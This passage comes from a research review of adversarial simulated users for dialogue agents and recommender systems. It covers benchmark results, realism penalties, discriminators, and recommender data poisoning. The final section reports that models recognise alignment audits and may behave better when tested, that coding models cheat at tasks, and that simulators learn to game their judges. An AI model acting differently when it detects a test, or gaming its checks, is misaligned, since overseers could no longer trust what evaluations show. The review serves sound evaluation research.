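| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
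| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| Retail | Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| Retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Retail | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.296 | – | 0.112 |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

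On the retail tasks, StressSim cut pass^4 by 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate for single conversations fell by much less, from 58.8% to 38.4% for Gemini and from 48.0% to 33.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both agents could still complete most of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but they did so less reliably, which lowers pass^4 more than it lowers the single-conversation rate.

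GPT-5.4 nano's success rate in single retail conversations fell only slightly, from 26.8% to 24.0%, and its rate on the airline tasks rose slightly. Its pass^4 was already too low to fall much on either. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each group has only 50 tasks and the researchers give no error ranges.

Handwritten customers did less damage than StressSim on the retail tasks. The impatient one raised Gemini's pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.392. The most effective one against Gemini wrote in sentence fragments and lowered its pass^4 to 0.144, compared with 0.100 for StressSim.

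The search did not find the worst customer within its usual number of conversations. With Gemini as the retail agent, doubling the search from 10 conversations per task to 20 lowered pass^4 from 0.168 to 0.100. Doubling it again left pass^4 unchanged, but lowered the chance that Gemini would succeed at least once in four attempts from 0.668 to 0.568.

### The tactics it found

Sharma and colleagues had a language model extract the tactics from the winning instructions and group similar ones, which produced eight families. The most common was conditional and staged disclosure, in which the user holds back a detail or a second request until a certain point in the conversation. It appeared in 48% of the winning instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% of those for τ-bench. An agent tested only with users who give every detail at the start gets little practice at waiting for one.

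The other tactics varied with the tasks. In MultiWOZ, half of the instructions had the user refer back to something said earlier instead of repeating it, such as asking for a train on the same day as the restaurant. More than a third had the user choose an option by comparison, such as the cheapest or the second on a list. Neither tactic appeared in τ-bench, where 18% of the instructions had the user handle several items or actions at once, and 14% had the user hesitate or change their mind when the agent asked for a final "yes". Another 8% put requests in an order where carrying out the first could block or alter the second.

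The search mostly made customers hard to keep track of, rather than making their messages hard to read. Typing errors and broken-up messages featured in only 10% of the MultiWOZ instructions and in none of the τ-bench instructions.

The families describe the tactics that the instructions tell the user to use, but a tactic may not have caused the failure that followed. The τ-bench shares add up to 82%, so at least 18% of those instructions fit none of the eight families.

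Instructions evolved against one agent did not always work well on another. Those evolved against GPT-5.4 nano lowered Gemini's retail pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.184, about two thirds of the drop achieved by instructions evolved against Gemini itself. They hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.296 with the standard user, 0.264 with these instructions, and 0.304 with those evolved against Gemini. Its score fell to 0.112 only when the search targeted GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

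StressSim's customer differs from the standard one in both its construction and its instructions, and the researchers did not test the three-part customer without the search. In the main experiment, the extra parts alone might have been enough to confuse an agent. In the transfer test, though, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as usual with three-part customers whose instructions were not tailored to it. For that agent at least, tailoring the instructions caused the drop in performance.

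Weak transfer is the best argument for searching for tactics, since no fixed list of difficult behaviours would have exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses to the same degree. It also limits what the scores can predict, because a tactic aimed at one agent's weaknesses produces the same low pass^4 whether real customers use it every day or once a year.

### Human checks on the validity judge

All of these results depend on the judge that decides which conversations count. Two human annotators applied the judge's rules to 100 conversations, roughly half of which the judge had marked invalid. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the final verdict, the judge's kappa was 0.679 with one annotator and 0.840 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.839.

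The judge's agreement with the annotators on information coverage was much lower, with a kappa of 0.343 for the first annotator and 0.736 for the second. The published rates imply that the judge faulted 13 conversations for missing information, and that the first annotator agreed on three of them and the second on eight. The judge and the first annotator still gave the same answer 90% of the time, but their kappa is low because nearly all conversations passed this check, which makes chance agreement high. Kappa between the two annotators was also only 0.525.

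The wording of the rule may be part of the cause. The formal definition requires the user to provide a detail before the agent does, but the judge's instructions also give credit when the agent mentions it first and the user explicitly accepts it. A user who answers "yes" to "Is that for six people?" could pass or fail depending on which version a reader applies.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the judge errs on the side of rejection when it checks for missing information. It caught every conversation that either annotator faulted for this, and a mistaken rejection only means that the simulator has to try again. The errors on the other checks are more of a concern. By the same arithmetic, the judge passed 51 of the 100 conversations, of which the first annotator would have rejected five and the second three. Most of the first annotator's five objections must concern behaviour, since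 the judge caught all the conversations with missing information.

If the error rate of 6% to 10% among accepted conversations also holds for StressSim's conversations, it is too small to explain the drop in pass^4 on the retail tasks. Whether it holds is uncertain, because the published figures combine conversations from all the benchmarks and agents. The search keeps only instructions whose conversations pass the judge, so it will also keep any whose conversations the judge wrongly accepts.

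Some of the published transcripts contain odd messages. The customer with the kettle asks about the return label in four consecutive messages after the agent has explained that it will arrive by email. Another customer, while choosing an office chair, announces "chef's knife ready" for no apparent reason. The odd messages did not cause either failure. The agent had already failed to submit the kettle's return before the repeated questions began, and it mistakenly exchanged the chair for an identical one after the customer had confirmed a different model.

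### Where the search fell short

A simple customer written by hand beat StressSim on all three MultiWOZ comparisons. The unavailable-service customer lowered Gemini's pass^4 from 0.916 to 0.160, while StressSim lowered it only to 0.620. Sharma and colleagues object that this customer preserved the goal less well. That was true for two agents, with 80% and 84% of conversations valid on the first attempt, but with Gemini 98% were valid. Even for the other two agents, the objection is weak because pass^4 counts only valid conversations.

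StressSim's search may have been unable to produce a customer who makes impossible requests. Shim and colleagues add such requests to the customer's goal, whereas StressSim keeps the goal fixed and changes only how the customer pursues it. Its published instructions also tell the planner not to invent facts or preferences. A customer could plausibly ask for a window seat the system cannot book, but the search cannot produce that customer if the instructions rule it out.

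The size of this effect is still puzzling. Shim and colleagues found that the same kind of customer lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on MultiWOZ by less than four percentage points, from 92.7% to 89.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer model, fell from 94.0% to 65.2% in single conversations. The two studies used different tasks and different models to play the customer, and either difference could explain the gap.

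All the agents ran at a low reasoning setting to save money. An agent that spent longer checking its notes before acting might well have tracked late details and compared options better, so the weaknesses may be smaller in a business system set up with more care. Success on every task could also be checked against a database. Where success is a matter of opinion, the search could end up exploiting the model that judges the outcome.

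Sharma and colleagues did not retrain any agent, and doing so with StressSim would take many conversations. A single search uses 1,000 (20 for each of 50 tasks), and the weak transfer between agents suggests that its results could go out of date as the agent's policy changed during training. The trained user model in MASP, by Liu and colleagues, does not have to start afresh because it keeps what it has learned from one conversation to the next.

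## How are adversarial users built for recommender systems?

Users usually respond to a recommender with actions such as skipping or clicking, not text. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) simulates new users of YouTube Music, who see a series of artists and choose whether to select or skip each one and whether to continue or stop. In *Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2019), a simulated shopper can skip, click or buy. An adversarial user of this kind can lower the policy's score only by responding differently to the same items, because it writes no text that could confuse the policy.

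The user model's responses are usually also the recommender's reward. In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, for example, an adversarial user could defeat the recommender by skipping every item, so its choices have to stay close to what real people are known to click on.

The evidence for that comes from logs, which have the same gap as recorded conversations. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RecSim NG* that logs often cannot show how people would have responded to other recommendations. Hsu and colleagues ran into this problem in practice and collected data from several policies, because user models fitted to one policy's logs often fail to predict responses to a new policy. The gap can be very wide, because a shop may stock millions of products and show each customer a few dozen. An adversary has the most freedom with products a customer never saw, because the logs contain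 no responses to them that could contradict it.

### An adversary that chooses what people saw

Logs can also leave it unclear what a missing click means. Suppose 5% of a film site's visitors click on a documentary. If the site showed it to 10% of visitors, half of those who saw it clicked, and the site should recommend it more widely. If the site showed it to 50%, only a tenth of those who saw it clicked. Public data sets rarely record everything that people saw, so the data can fit either case.

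The rule that determines which items each person sees is called the exposure mechanism. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, apply the worst-case objective to it. They start with a hard limit: the adversary may choose any data distribution within a distance ρ of the one that would remain if exposure had no influence. They then turn the limit into a price, which gives

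min over f of max over q of [ E( δ(y, f) / q ) − α·W(q, q₀) ].

Here f is the recommender's prediction of a person's response to an item, y is the recorded response, and δ measures the error. The adversary chooses q, the assumed probability that the person saw the item, and q₀ is the true probability. Dividing by q gives more weight to items that people seldom saw, so an error counts twice when q is 0.5 and ten times when q is 0.1. The adversary can raise the total by giving a low q to the items where the recommender's errors are largest. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, and α sets the penalty for moving q away from q₀. If α were zero, the adversary would treat every item as one that almost nobody saw.

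Nobody knows q₀, and W is hard to compute for neural networks. In practice, Xu and colleagues make the adversary a second recommender model, g, and charge it for predicting the recorded responses badly:

min over f of max over g of [ E( δ(y, f) / G(g) ) − α·E( δ(y, g) ) ],

where G turns g's scores into probabilities. They reason that an earlier recommender often decided what people saw, so a model that predicts the responses well probably resembles it. This is a looser limit than distance from the true mechanism. The researchers also prove a bound on the worst-case error, but it applies to the version with the distance.

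The two models take turns, one training step each, with learning rates that shrink at different speeds. The recommender moves first, so that the adversary can respond with the choice that is worst for the recommender. According to earlier theory, if the speeds differ enough, training settles at a point that is locally optimal for a game played in that order, except in some degenerate cases.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on clicks they generated from real film and book ratings. They built the exposure mechanism themselves, so they knew the true probabilities. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the recommender's top ten included the item a person chose next. MLP is an ordinary neural network, and GMF is a simpler model that matches people to items.

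| Data and recommender | No correction for exposure | Estimated exposure, no adversary | Adversarial exposure | True exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, MLP | 39.43 | 39.24 | 40.32 | 39.68 |
| MovieLens, GMF | 39.00 | 39.47 | 39.08 | 39.10 |
| Goodreads, MLP | 31.78 | 30.61 | 33.45 | 33.82 |
| Goodreads, GMF | 29.59 | 31.36 | 32.51 | 33.50 |

The second and third columns of numbers use the same type of model to estimate exposure, so the difference between them comes from the adversarial training. Adversarial training helped in three of the four cases, most clearly on Goodreads. In the top row, it did better than training with the true exposure probabilities, so more accurate exposure estimates cannot fully explain its success there.

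When tested on the original data without correction for exposure, the method improved the best recommender for each of three data sets by between 0.5 and 1.2 percentage points. The researchers also used the adversary's probabilities to predict the results of eight live experiments on Walmart.com. For a top-five version of the measure, the average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the standard offline test and 0.14 for two other corrections. Every recommender in those experiments was trained with the adversarial method, so the experiments show that the method helps to forecast live results, but not that it improves recommendations for live customers.

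This work trains a recommender against an optimised adversary, but the adversary is not a user. It changes what people saw without changing their tastes. The recommender learns to predict single responses from a fixed data set, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning plans over a whole session.

### A minimax that makes the user realistic

The title of *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), seems to promise the missing piece. Their simulated user sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. The probability of clicking on item i is

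exp(η·r_i) / [ sum over all items j on the page of exp(η·r_j) ],

where r_i is the reward the user would get from the item, given what they clicked on before, and η controls how consistently they choose the best one. Clicking on nothing counts as an item with its own reward. With η at 1 and three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the user picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The rewards are unknown, so Chen and colleagues learn them from recorded clicks by solving

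min over r of max over φ of [ expected r of the simulated clicks − R(φ)/η − r of the real clicks ].

φ is the simulated user's rule for clicking, and R(φ) is a penalty that keeps it from becoming too predictable. Training adjusts φ to collect more reward, and adjusts r to give real clicks more reward than simulated ones. The reward function therefore acts as a discriminator, and the contest pushes the simulated user towards clicking as real people do.

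The formula does not include the recommendation policy's score, so it does not favour users who are hard to serve. The researchers prove that, for one common choice of R, the contest is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded clicks most probable. Statisticians have long fitted models of consumer choice this way without an adversary.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies on the finished user model. They could not run a live test, so they tested the policies on a second user model, fitted to 1,000 other readers of the same news platform. With five articles on a page, their main policy got a click rate of 0.77 from these simulated readers, compared with 0.65 for the strongest method built on a different user model. Both user models were fitted to logs from the same platform, so they could share errors about articles that the platform seldom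 showed.

A discriminator can still reduce the reward a policy gets from exploiting loopholes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) scales each simulated reward by the discriminator's estimate that the session is real. A policy that finds a strange sequence of items on which the simulated user always clicks then gets little reward for it, provided that the discriminator rates the session as unlikely to be real. The policy also gets reward for producing realistic sessions, which pulls it towards the old recommender's behaviour.

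### A limit on unusual actions

Engineers at the Chinese shopping site Taobao found a simpler way to keep a policy close to the situations its data covers. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) simulates the site's customers, who respond to a page of search results by buying, turning the page or leaving. The policy ranks the products and gets a reward of 1 for a purchase. Its task is product search, which is close to recommendation but starts from a customer's request.

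The simulator was most accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, and a powerful learning algorithm could do well in simulation and badly on the real site. The obvious remedy is to penalise distance from the old policy, but in practice Shi and colleagues could not consult that policy directly. They noticed instead that its actions, each a list of numbers that determines the ranking, had mostly been small. They therefore reduced the reward for large ones:

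r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0)).

Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the size above which the penalty starts, and ρ is the penalty's strength. Shi and colleagues used a μ of 0.01 and a ρ of 1, so a purchase earned the full reward after an action of size 0.01 and half of it after an action of size 1.01.

In tests with real customers, the policy trained with the limit always brought in more revenue and more sales than the one trained without it. In separate live comparisons, customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages ranked by a policy trained in the simulator, against 9.6% and 9.8% for two methods that learned directly from the logs. This is unusually good evidence that a policy can be made to rely less on a simulator's errors. However, the limit involves no adversary, and it is crude because a small action can still be unusual.

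*Virtual-Taobao* also omits much of the sequential nature of recommendation. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the simulator because it contains no specific products and the policy's actions have no effect on the user's next round. A policy trained there cannot learn that a poor page now might put a customer off later.

### Pessimism about what the logs omit

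An adversary can do the same job more selectively by objecting only where the logs offer no support. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use recorded data to train a model that predicts what follows each action, including the reward. They then alternate between improving a policy inside that model and making the model worse for the policy. The aim is

max over π of [ min over T in M of V(π, T) ],

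where V(π, T) is the policy's expected return if model T is correct. M contains every model whose predictions stay close to those of the best-fitting model, on average, over the recorded situations. The limit ignores situations that the data do not cover, so there the adversary can be as pessimistic as it likes. In practice, the researchers train the model to minimise

λ·V(π, T) − [ average log-probability that T gives to the recorded outcomes ].

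The second term rewards accuracy on the data, and λ, which is kept small, controls how strongly the model is trained against the policy. The usual worst-case guarantee holds if the true environment lies in M.

A recommender could use a user model in place of T. Suppose a film site has never shown horror films to people who watch only costume dramas. An ordinary user model has no data on how they would respond, and might predict that 30% would click. If that prediction is too high, a policy will learn to fill their pages with horror. The adversarial model can lower the prediction to nearly zero without contradicting any record, so the policy learns to avoid horror. This also rules out horror films that these viewers would have loved, and a site that relied on this method alone would keep recommending what it always had.

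Rigter and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. Across twelve data sets of robots running and hopping, it scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial updates and 773 for the best earlier method. The 826 total uses the best of three settings for each data set, and one of those settings had no adversary. When they chose the setting without using test results, the total was 786. On a set of maze tasks, the method scored 67, far below the 378 scored by a method that learns no model of the environment. Nobody appears to have published a version for recommender systems.

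*Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (Woo, Garakani and colleagues, 2025) describes LAAC, the closest related method that researchers have tried on recommendation. A language model suggests films that a viewer's records don't cover, and a small policy learns to improve on those suggestions. The adversary is a critic that estimates how much the viewer would like each film. Training pushes the critic to rate the language model's suggestions above the policy's choices. One penalty keeps the critic's estimates consistent with the recorded ratings, and another keeps its estimates for the suggestions close to those for films the viewer rated.

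On a sample of MovieLens ratings, LAAC included the next film a viewer rated in its top ten 7.2% of the time, against 6.4% for a standard neural recommender, and its lists covered more of the less popular films. Woo and colleagues also trained both models on ratings from 90 men and tested them on the full mix of viewers. The two were then almost equal in accuracy (6.2% and 6.1%), but LAAC's lists were still more varied. All these tests used recorded ratings rather than simulated users.

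### Fake users in the training data

Most search results for adversarial users of recommenders are about a different problem, data poisoning, in which people create fake accounts to manipulate rankings. *Adversarial Recommendation* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2018) automates this. A generator first learns to produce rating profiles that look real. The attacker then adjusts the ratings step by step, retraining a copy of the recommender each time to check whether the change furthers a goal such as pushing a competitor's product off the top of other people's lists.

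This study also optimises fake users and limits them so that they stay realistic. But the fake ratings harm everyone else by changing what the recommender learns about real people. The recommender also does not know about the attack and is never trained to withstand it. A site should find and delete a fake profile, whereas it should serve a difficult customer well.

### How much recent work there is

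Very little work exists on adversarial users for recommender systems. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a simulated user to be the worst plausible one for a recommender, or to have trained a recommender against such a user. Research on simulated users for recommendation is active, but it aims to make them accurate. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), a study of simulated users for advertising, observes that existing language-model simulators mainly learn to copy people's actions. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey and research agenda, compares simulators by how well they match real users, how far developers can control them, how much of their reasoning is visible, and how well their actions are calibrated, but not by how difficult the simulated users are.

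Several recent papers use similar terms for something other than adversarial users. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) tests the "robustness" of its own simulator, which stays stable when the researchers rephrase prompts or add noise to the user's history but becomes less stable over longer sessions and in new domains. In *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025), the adversary is a discriminator that compares the recommender with an expert one. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on rewards from a model of each user's engagement, so the training depends on that model's accuracy, and a policy could exploit the model's errors.

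*SimRec* (2026) comes closest in form, because it can train the user and the recommender together. Its simulated user has a need, such as a particular kind of product, and replies in words to questions and suggestions. A separate check decides whether the recommended item meets that need, so the simulated user does not decide the score. An adversarial version would need the same safeguard. But *SimRec* rewards both sides when the recommendation succeeds, so the simulated user learns to be easy to help. Because the two roles share one set of parameters, it could also learn to give hints that suit this recommender but that no real shopper would give.

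## How is the adversary kept plausible?

Rewarding an adversary for making the agent fail does not require it to behave like a person. Researchers add that requirement by limiting what the adversary can do, penalizing behaviour that is rare among real users, rejecting conversations that a discriminator or judge rates as unrealistic, or requiring the adversary to preserve the user's goal. Most systems combine at least two of these methods because each allows some impossible users and excludes some real ones.

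### Limiting what the adversary can do

A developer can give the adversary a fixed menu of behaviours, such as the four types of difficult customer from Shim and colleagues. Their program tightly limits what the simulated customer can say. A tangential customer's remark, for instance, has to be a factual question, a request for an opinion, an opinion or a plain statement. Their customers don't learn, but an adversary could be trained to choose which behaviour from the same menu to use and when.

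A menu is easy to inspect, and developers can base every item on evidence about real customers. But it limits the adversary's ability to find weaknesses that nobody thought of, which is much of the reason for training one. For example, StressSim's rule against inventing preferences may have kept it from finding the unavailable-service customer.

An adversary limited to a menu of plausible behaviours can still be implausible, because the menu doesn't show how often people do each thing. Shim and colleagues' program adds three impossible requests to the goal of every customer designed to make them. Many people ask for a window seat that the booking system can't reserve, but few would make two more such requests during the same booking.

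### Charging for improbable behaviour

The adversary can instead pay for each departure from ordinary behaviour, at a price that rises with its rarity:

adversary's score = −(policy's success) − β × (improbability in nats).

A nat is a logarithmic unit, and each extra nat means that behaviour is about 2.7 times less likely among ordinary users. If ordinary users withhold a date until asked in 13.5% of conversations, a simulated user who always does so incurs a penalty of −ln 0.135, or 2 nats. The penalty is 12 nats for always doing something that ordinary users do in one conversation out of 163,000, and zero for doing everything as often as they do. The weight β sets how much each nat counts against the simulated user.

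In an invented example, the adversary can choose between three users.

| Simulated user | Agent's success | Cost in nats | Score at β = 0.01 | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Withholds a date until asked | 0.5 | 2 | −0.52 | −0.70 | −2.50 |
| Denies their own name | 0.1 | 12 | −0.22 | −1.30 | −12.10 |

When β is 0.01, the penalty is too small to matter, and the adversary denies its own name. At 0.1 it withholds the date, which is the kind of difficulty the agent should practise with. At 1 it behaves like an ordinary user, so the training is no longer adversarial. The useful range is 0.04 to 0.15.

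β also sets a limit on how rare a behaviour can be. The agent succeeds 0.8 of the time with the ordinary user, so the adversary can gain at most 0.8 by making it fail every time. At a β of 0.1, a cost of 8 nats cancels that gain. The adversary therefore never profits from always doing something that ordinary users do in fewer than about one conversation in 3,000. A developer can work backwards from this: to admit behaviour as rare as one conversation in 10,000, β has to be below about 0.087.

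If the adversary may vary its behavior between conversations, its best mixture weights each possible conversation by the ordinary user's probability of producing it times exp(−success/β). The adapted version of Reddi and colleagues' curriculum has the same form, with β as the temperature.

### Adaptive stress testing

The penalty for improbable behavior comes from the testing of safety-critical machines. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They point out that a simulator can almost always produce a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any self-driving system to prevent the crash. Engineers learn little from such a failure, so Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

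Their adversary controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each step it receives a reward of log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s. At the end it receives a fixed bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty that is smaller the closer the system came to failing. This penalty guides the search towards near misses and then towards failures. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

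If the bonus for failure is large enough, likelihood only affects how failures rank against each other. The score with β trades failure off against likelihood, so a common customer who causes occasional trouble can outrank a very rare one who always causes it. The adversary in adaptive stress testing also gets the highest reward for the single most probable path to failure. In a conversation, that would favour the blandest wording, because common words are penalised least. Measuring the penalty relative to an ordinary user avoids this, since varied wording is not penalised if ordinary users vary theirs as much.

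Lee and colleagues also ran a differential version, which searches for events in which the new collision-avoidance system fails but the older one does not. Like regret, it gives no reward for situations that neither system could handle.

An adversary rewarded for likelihood may also learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They replaced the usual learning algorithm with Go-Explore, which was built for problems where rewards give little guidance. Go-Explore found failures of a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

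For conversations, the probabilities have to come from a language model, and the choice of model matters. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied adaptive stress testing to text, using a malicious adversary that tries to draw unsafe output from a model. The model under test supplied the probabilities, and it assigned lower probabilities to prompts written by people than to text generated by a language model. The human prompts were meant to provoke, which may explain part of the difference, but a penalty based on such a model would probably penalize the way real customers write.

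A model fine-tuned on real users' messages is a better reference, but it will be least accurate about rare behaviour, where it has the fewest examples. Training will lead the adversary towards anything harmful that the reference wrongly rates as common. Averaging the penalty over the length of a message, as Hardy and colleagues do, also lets the adversary dilute it with ordinary text. A denial with a penalty of 12 nats on its own adds only 0.06 nats per word in 200 words of ordinary chat.

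### Discriminators and Turing rewards

A discriminator can estimate the same penalty without an explicit model of users. In DIAL, by Zhu and colleagues, the discriminator estimates the probability p that the session is real after each user message. The message's reward is the change in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.2 gives a reward of −1.39. A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and simulated sessions would end each session with log-odds equal to the log of the ratio between the session's probability under real users and its probability under the simulator. The average of this value over simulated sessions is minus the simulator's improbability in nats.

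Zhu and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions with their mental-health chatbot. In each round, they took the two messages that made a simulated session look most artificial and sampled eight alternatives. They trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing alternative, using only pairs in which the preferred message made the session look more real and the rejected one made it look less real. They argue that a fixed set of comparisons in each round is harder for the simulator to exploit than a score it optimizes continuously.

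Before these rounds, team members comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the real one 67% of the time. After three rounds, they picked it 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The simulator also became better at predicting the chatbot's faults. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between problem rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after the third. Fourteen versions is a small sample, but this test is more useful than judging appearance alone because it compares the simulator with what happened to real users.

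Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a large language model as the judge. Their simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes the next message of a particular person. The judge sees that person's earlier messages, the real next message and the simulated one, and gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems the likelier human one, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

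(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A tie scores 4 and earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated more human than the real ones. They also penalised messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

Next, 360 people tried to pick the real message from each pair. They chose the simulated message 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, compared with 49% and 41% for the fine-tuned model that the training started from. A perfect imitation would score 50%. The chat result exceeds that by more than its five-point margin of error, so the simulator may still have been exaggerating what makes a message look typical of someone. A filter that favors such exaggeration would reject the real message more often than the imitation.

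### How simulators fool their judges

Any fixed judge has its own loopholes. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what someone would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge model awarded up to one point for matching the meaning of the real reply and up to one for including all its information. When the Qwen model could reason before replying, its reward rose to about 1.8 out of 2.

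After training, the simulator's replies were absurd. It produced implausibly long monologues, reaffirmed details already known and asked needless questions. Sometimes it offered several possible replies in parentheses or repeated the previous turns word for word. In 100 comparisons with real replies, human judges never preferred the trained simulator, whereas they had preferred the untrained model 36.5% of the time. The average log-probability that the simulator gave to real replies fell from −3.56 to −10.2. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these behaviors but led to others.

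This judge scored content, not realism. The researchers had considered scoring style and intention too, but even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, agreed only weakly with people on these (correlations of about 0.35). The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the small model that judged in training, so a stronger judge would have helped. Training the simulator to assign high probability to real replies worked much better, and human judges then preferred its replies 49.75% of the time. A simulator trained this way is also a natural reference for the improbability penalty, because its training heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to something people really said.

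Gul and colleagues tested judges of realism while developing UserLM-2.0. They trained versions of the simulator with different rewards for sounding natural, then counted the conversations that at least one of three detectors classified as human.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Language model rates each conversation from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model chooses between a real and a simulated conversation | 24.5% |
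| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Three of the four realism rewards made the simulator less realistic than using no realism reward did. Retraining the discriminator fixed most of this, but only by the lenient standard of one detector in three. The gain was small because the simulator already passed 68.2% of the time before this training. Its average score fell from 25.3% to 9.4% on the strictest measure, a discriminator trained specifically to recognise that simulator. Training had removed some obvious faults but introduced new recognisable patterns.

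Unlike these simulators, an adversarial user is rewarded for making an agent fail, so its training would also reinforce any damaging behaviour that the judge overlooks.

### Realism checks in alignment audits

Researchers who audit AI models for misaligned behaviour also need realistic tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model, the auditor, to play the user and simulate the results of any software that the tested model tries to use. The auditor follows instructions for a scenario and adapts as the conversation develops. Petri is a stress test without either half of the full method, because the auditor does not learn from one audit to the next and the audit does not retrain the tested model.

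Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The developers also added names, places and background to the scenario instructions, because the auditor had been inventing unrealistic details when these were missing. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models appeared to recognise the test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%.

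The classifier has to leave in place the oddities that a scenario may need for its test, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, while flagging flaws such as a user who talks like nobody else. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little. Realism also weakened some tests, because the developers had moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with routine material, and some models missed them. A low rate of misbehaviour could then mean only that the test never reached the model's weakness, much as when β is 1 and the adversary behaves like an ordinary user.

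The checks are now used regularly but remain optional. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and lists realism among the main changes in Petri's third version. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current software, the filter is off by default. When a user turns it on, it requires a realism score of at least 0.6 unless they change the threshold.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a "realism win rate" to measure the remaining gap between audits and real conversations. This is the share of comparisons in which a judge rates the audit as more realistic than the real conversation, so an undetectable audit would score 50%. In tests of whether coding models cheat at their tasks, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor worked with real system prompts, tool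 definitions and code, and the rate of cheating did not change significantly. Real materials limit the adversary because they leave it less to make up.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the tested model to make the auditor's moves more realistic. The auditor drafts four versions of its next move. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and the auditor revises it, then they repeat the critique and revision once. Copies of the tested model then choose the move that looks most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so most audits remained easy to spot.

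The auditor also drifted from its assignment as its moves became more realistic. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the purpose of the test into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computation for longer audits instead, they found more worrying behaviour but in less realistic conversations, which is the same trade-off that β controls.

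However, more realism did not always make the auditor less effective. In ordinary audits of Sonnet 4.6, the auditor tended to make a harmful request openly and get a refusal. In the realistic audits, it placed the request inside routine work and built up to it gradually, and the model complied more often. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four tested models and fell for GPT-5.5.

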